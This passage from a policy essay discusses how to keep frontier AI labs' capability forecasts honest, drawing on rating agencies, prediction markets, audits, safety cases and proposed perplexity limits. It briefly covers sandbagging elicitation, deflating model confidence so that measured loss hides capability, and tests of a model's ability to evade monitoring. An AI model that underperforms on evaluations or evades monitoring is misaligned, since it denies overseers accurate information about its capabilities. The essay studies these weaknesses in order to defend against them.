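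A separate team inside the same firm may help. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on complex debt securities, which found that a rating agency's surveillance team made more accurate judgements than its ratings team, which was closer to the business. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This supports separating a lab's safety assessors from its product staff, but only if somebody acts when the two groups disagree.

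S&P's switch made it less financially independent, and the result should carry over fairly directly to AI evaluation. The bias appeared where fees were high and the bonds were weaker. An AI evaluator that depends on a few very large companies is in a similar position to an agency earning high fees, and a model close to a threshold leaves plenty of room for judgement. The bias would be harder to detect in AI, though. Jiang and colleagues could compare two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, and defaults eventually expose bad ratings. Two AI evaluators seldom judge the same model against the same threshold using the same evidence.

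### Prediction markets at Google and Ford

Some companies have tried using internal prediction markets to get better forecasts from their employees without moving anyone to a new team. Employees trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. If a contract that pays $1 when a product launches on time trades at 70 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of an on-time launch at about 70%.

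Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied such markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company. The markets had few traders and weak incentives, yet they beat the companies' expert forecasters, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. Because that measure squares the errors, the typical error fell by less, at most about 13% (√0.75 ≈ 0.87). That is still useful for a company planning production or staffing, and it suggests that the experts had missed or ignored something their colleagues knew.

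Google's market was too optimistic about outcomes that were good for the company. The bias shrank over time. Experienced traders with good records tended to bet against it, and they could profit by correcting their colleagues' optimism.

The markets gave employees some independence from their managers, because no manager had to approve the price. They also drew on information that outsiders lacked. But the traders still worked for the company and could benefit from its success, so they had little financial independence from it. Adding more traders will not correct for optimism that they all share.

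The results from Google and Ford should carry over reasonably well to markets on benchmark scores, launch dates and revenue, since a lab can ask many such questions and soon learn the answers. A market on capability thresholds would be much weaker. Only a small group of employees may be allowed to see the most sensitive tests, and some of them run the tests, so they could bet on a low score and then put less effort into elicitation. Somebody would also have to rule on how the contract pays out. If the company made that ruling, a trader who thought the model was dangerous could make money by betting that the company would deny it.

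## Proposals for separating forecasts from release decisions

A company that wants honest capability predictions can change who makes them, who checks them, when outsiders hear them, or how much a decision depends on anyone's judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic instead made it less burdensome to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Most other proposals leave that burden in place and try to keep it from influencing the forecast.

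### Separate teams inside the company

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers already keep the people who assess a model apart from those who build it. Some also appoint methodology reviewers, who check the tests for places where another method would have led to a different conclusion. A developer may also separate the assessors from the executives who decide on a release. This gives the assessors some distance from project pressures and makes particular executives answerable for stopping a launch or accepting the remaining risk. When several teams share that responsibility, each can assume that another has dealt with the problem.

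Separating the teams is easy, since a lab mostly has to change its reporting lines, and it reduces the cruder kinds of pressure. A launch manager who can't affect a tester's promotion has less influence over the tester's estimate. But a forecaster who never spoke to the builders would be less accurate, though more independent. Before training, the builders know best how much computing power a run will use, what they have changed in the model's design and which new algorithms they expect to pay off. The Forum describes research and assessment teams working together to identify the runs most likely to bring a jump in capability. Some developers have also begun building dashboards that track a model's results during training.

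A lab can avoid much of this trade-off by giving control of the forecast to people who are not building the model, while still sharing information freely with them. The builders would have to give these forecasters the training plan and earlier results. They could attach a written objection to the forecast but could not edit it.

Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) proposes a further division of work, adapted from a model that banks and many other companies use. The research and product teams that create a risk are responsible for managing it. Risk and compliance specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors tell the board whether both groups are doing their jobs. If a lab used this model for capability predictions, the team planning a training run might write the first estimate, and the risk staff might question its assumptions and file their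 own. The auditors might then check whether anyone lowered an estimate after learning the launch date.

Internal auditors report to the board, typically through its audit committee, and are independent of senior management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues that internal auditors could identify ineffective risk practices, give directors more accurate information about risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. A forecaster whose manager had pressured her could show an internal auditor the relevant documents without sending confidential material outside the company.

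Schuett also warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious for capability predictions, because few people know what a good forecast of a dangerous ability looks like. Banks' risk departments and internal auditors did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. A board can make capture harder by hiring the head of audit itself, excluding company shares from that person's pay, and requiring its own consent for any dismissal. Even then, auditors could probably judge whether staff had kept an honest record of their forecasts long before they could judge the quality of those forecasts.

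### Who checks from outside, and who pays

An outsider can inspect the same record without their career depending on the company. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Aidan Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose having an independent party assess whether a company follows its own safety framework. They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. The design choices include who conducts the review, what the reviewer can see, how much the public learns and how the findings affect development and deployment. Reviews can leak secrets, cost money and damage a company's reputation, though Homewood and colleagues think practices from other industries would reduce these problems.

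A compliance review, like the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, can protect a forecast only if the framework commits the lab to making one. The reviewer can then ask for the dated forecast, compare it with later versions and find out who changed it.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues make a more demanding proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors would use deep and secure access to confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four assurance levels to show readers how rigorous an audit was, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company.

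That range matters because a team that deliberately forecasts low can support the lower figure with an accurate but selective memo. An auditor who reads only the memo will find nothing wrong, but might detect the bias with access to earlier drafts, messages and discarded test results. That access would expose some of the lab's most valuable secrets to an outsider, perhaps for months. A lab could limit the exposure by keeping complete records of every forecast and letting the auditor pick a few at random to examine in full. Staff would not know in advance which ones the auditor would choose.

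An auditor with excellent access may still be lenient with a client that chooses and pays it. The Gujarat trial suggests addressing this by paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random. In an AI version, every large developer would pay a levy, and an independent body would set the fees and randomly assign an auditor to each review. Funding should not be an obstacle, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, and a levy of 0.05% of revenue on those two companies alone would raise $50 million a year.

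Finding enough auditors would be harder. If five organisations can assess a biological threshold and three of them do other work for the lab, the lottery has only two left to choose from. The lab could guess which one would be picked, and both auditors would know they might want its business later. The fund could pay to train new auditors and bar them from working for the labs for a few years after a review, but building a larger pool would take time.

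If companies control the fund, they may prefer undemanding auditors, and if a government does, officials may use it to favour or punish particular firms. A fixed formula for the levy and long, non-renewable terms for the fund's directors would help with both problems, but the auditors' work would still need random checks.

### Telling outsiders before training

If a lab tells a government office or outside evaluator what capabilities it expects before a training run, the recipient has time to prepare tests and defences. It also has a record of the lab's assumptions from before anyone knew the result. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created a limited version of this in the United States by requiring companies to tell the federal government about planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to report their plans, security measures and test results, but not a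 capability forecast. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies to fill in. Every three to six months, the developer would give an outside auditor its benchmark scores and its scaling laws, or its estimates of when its models might pass the early thresholds. The chief executive and the rest of the company would also receive periodic forecasts.

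When a developer passes those thresholds, METR's template makes the forecast a condition for further training. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer must write a safety case, a structured argument that the larger model will not cross a dangerous threshold before the necessary protections are in place. The evidence includes test results, scaling laws and transcripts of the model's work. An internal committee and an outside organisation must approve the case, and the developer must stop before training goes beyond what the case allows. At Anthropic and OpenAI, outside reviewers can criticise a decision but can't block it.

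Small changes in a safety case can greatly change how much compute a lab may use. Suppose a lab's largest model scores 40% on a test of dangerous ability, its models gain 10 points with every fourfold increase in compute, and the lab believes that 60% would be dangerous. With a 15-point margin for error, the lab may train a model forecast to score up to 45%, which allows twice the compute used for its largest model. With a 5-point margin, it may train one forecast to score up to 55%, which allows eight times the compute (4^1.5 = 8). A developer that wants a bigger run can therefore argue for a smaller margin without changing any test result, which is a good reason to have someone else approve the safety case.

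METR also proposes that developers publish two sets of scores in advance. The first set gives the scores below which a developer is confident that its model is not dangerous, and the second gives its best estimate of what a dangerous model would score. Publishing these scores makes it harder for a company to dismiss a test as uninformative after its model scores high.

A slow or timid reviewer could hold up an expensive training run. A deadline would help, but the policy would have to specify what happens if the reviewer misses it. The lab would gain by answering questions slowly if silence counted as approval, while the reviewer could stop a run without giving a reason if silence counted as refusal. A better rule might require written reasons by the deadline and let a second outside organisation hear an appeal. METR cautions that its frontier measures may be inadequate for developers of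 the most advanced models. These measures also make each forecast more consequential, which would increase the kind of pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic unless the outside approval is real.

Sharing a forecast could also reveal a planned training run and its expected results, which are among the things competitors most want to know. If the company's shares trade publicly, recipients could profit by trading on the information. A lab could share the full forecast with only a few named officials and evaluators, and tell the public only that it had filed one. Outsiders would then have to trust those recipients to object if the forecast looked wrong.

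The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers may preregister an assessment by writing down the research questions, test procedures, scoring criteria and planned analysis before they begin. This makes it harder to pick out a reassuring result or change the pass mark afterwards. However, the Forum warns that evaluators often discover flaws in an experiment only when they run it, so a fixed plan could commit them to a bad test. Evaluators could date and explain every change and, where practical, also report the result under the original plan, so that readers can see whether the change affected the outcome.

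### An illustrative sealed-forecast scheme

Several of these ideas can be combined in one scheme, as in the following example, which is invented along with its numbers. A lab is about to train a large model. Its training team, a separate internal team and an outside organisation each forecast what the model will be able to do. A fourth party, the resolver, has no stake in the lab and decides how the forecasts turned out.

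1. The resolver writes the questions, so the lab can't choose only easy ones. Some ask for the probability that the model will cross each capability threshold, and others ask for its scores on 40 tests. Each question specifies the tools, the number of attempts and the hours of elicitation.
2. The lab gives all three forecasters the same file, with the training plan, the results of smaller models and the scores of earlier ones.
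3. Each forecaster files its numbers and reasons without seeing the others'. It also deposits a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters the contents. The file includes a long random string, because otherwise someone could guess "15%" and check the guess against the fingerprint.
4. After training, the resolver supervises the tests, rules on the questions and publishes the errors of all three forecasters. The lab can't reveal only its best forecast.

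The executives see the forecasts as soon as all three are submitted, because they need time to prepare safeguards. That gives the training team a reason to distort its forecast, but the lab can limit the effect by acting on the median. Suppose the lab must start building safeguards if the median probability of a crossing is at least 20%. The training team believes the probability is 30%, the internal team 20% and the outsider 35%, so the median would be 30% if all three reported what they believed. If the training team reports 10% to protect its schedule, the median falls to 20%, and the lab still has to start. Reporting 1% would not lower the median any further. This protection fails if the internal team distorts its forecast in the same direction, for example because its members own the same shares.

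| Forecaster | Reported probability | Brier score if the model crosses | Brier score if it does not | Score if the resolver is 60% sure it crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Internal team | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Outsider | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The last column deals with models in Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity", where even a neutral expert can't give a firm yes or no. If the resolver's probability of a crossing is q and the forecast is r, the score is

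q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

which is lowest when r equals q. A forecaster scored this way does best by honestly reporting what she expects the resolver to conclude. The drawback is that she is now predicting an opinion, so a resolver who consistently underestimates danger would reward forecasters who do the same.

Scores from one model prove almost nothing. Suppose a team's forecasts say 15%, but models cross the threshold 30% of the time. After n resolved cases, the observed share of crossings has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/n). The gap of 0.15 reaches two standard errors when

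n = 4 × 0.21/0.15² ≈ 37

Even then, the observed gap would fall below that level by chance about half the time. A lab with four thresholds and two major models a year would produce eight cases a year, so it would need more than four and a half years to reach 37. If a model that crosses one threshold is likely to cross others, the cases would not be independent, and the lab would need more of them and therefore more time.

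Forecasts of test scores reveal bias sooner, since about 16 independent scores are enough to detect an average bias of 5 points when errors typically vary by 10. The 40 tests on a single model don't provide 40 independent scores, though, since an unexpectedly good training method will raise many of them together. If the errors on any two tests have a correlation of ρ, then m tests are worth

m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

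independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 40 tests are worth only about three, and even 400 would be worth little more. The lab would need about five models, or two and a half years, to detect the bias. That is still almost twice as fast as waiting for threshold rulings.

Comparing different forecasters' predictions gives an even earlier warning. If the training team forecasts about the same benchmark scores as the internal team but much lower scores on the weapons tests, the board can see the difference before anyone trains the model. The board can't tell from this difference which team is right, but it can ask both to explain their reasoning while there is still time to run more experiments.

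A lab would object that the outsider and the resolver learn its training plans. The resolver can protect some of this information by publishing only the errors, such as "six points above forecast", and not the scores. If the lab stops training after an alarming forecast, the resolver could still score part of the forecast using questions about early checkpoints.

### Replacing judgement with a measured limit

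In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that would depend much less on anyone's opinion of whether a model is dangerous. Labs would agree not to pass certain values of perplexity and other measurements until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens (words or pieces of words) that actually come next in a text, then

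log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + … + log p_N)

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's expectation that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki added that he did not know what they would be. In natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step.

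On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable AI may be relative to people, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They also argued that cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules, and said that OpenAI had put itself at a real competitive disadvantage when it paused work on its most capable models in September.

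Perplexity is easier to forecast than whether a model will cross a biological weapons threshold, partly because measuring it doesn't require a virologist to judge the model's ideas. Companies can also predict loss accurately from smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 and Marin did for its Delphi series. A lab would know before training whether a run was likely to exceed the limit, and an outsider with the same data could check the prediction. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on.

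Perplexity cannot show which dangerous abilities a model has. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. With an agreed limit, labs would not have to make that prediction for every model, but someone would still have to guess where to set the limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in detail in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

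His first objection is that loss does not capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. As Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from training after pretraining. Pretraining has improved markedly again since GPT-5.3, so loss is more informative about recent models than about those of 2024 and 2025.

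In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would leave untouched. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The estimate barely changed when perplexity was measured on code, web text or other data. If the result carried over to closed models, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Suppose the frontier gains 20 points a year on a capability index and labs agree to stop 10 points short of a level they consider dangerous. Models at the cap would still gain about 10 points in a year, using up the whole margin. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over, especially since a cap would push labs to put more effort into everything it did not cover.

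Kaplan's second objection is that labs could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. For instance, a lab could make its model less confident. If the model gives the right token a probability of 60% instead of 80%, its loss on that token rises from 0.22 to 0.51, although it may still rank the token first. The lab could restore the confidence after the measurement. An outside tester could look for this trick, but a lab that wanted to hide progress could find subtler ones. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most of the alternatives.

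Even honest labs could get misleading comparisons. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, and the second appears far better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy and that they had not yet made a specific proposal. Differences in training data and methods are harder to remove, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had measured its models on only a small amount of text outside their training data.

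The third objection is about how labs would respond to the limit. Kaplan expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods, then make a large jump as soon as the limit moved. Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar argument in a comment on Davidmanheim's post and said he would prefer caps on computing power or delays before deployment.

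Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover much of what loss misses, but each addition would require more of the judgement that a single number was supposed to replace. Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about how to judge research acceleration, and the results of monitoring-evasion tests depend heavily on elicitation.

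OpenAI's proposal also requires someone to decide when a lab may pass the limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. If each lab judged whether it had met its own milestone, a lab with a larger training run ready to start would have a strong reason to decide that its new monitoring method was good enough.
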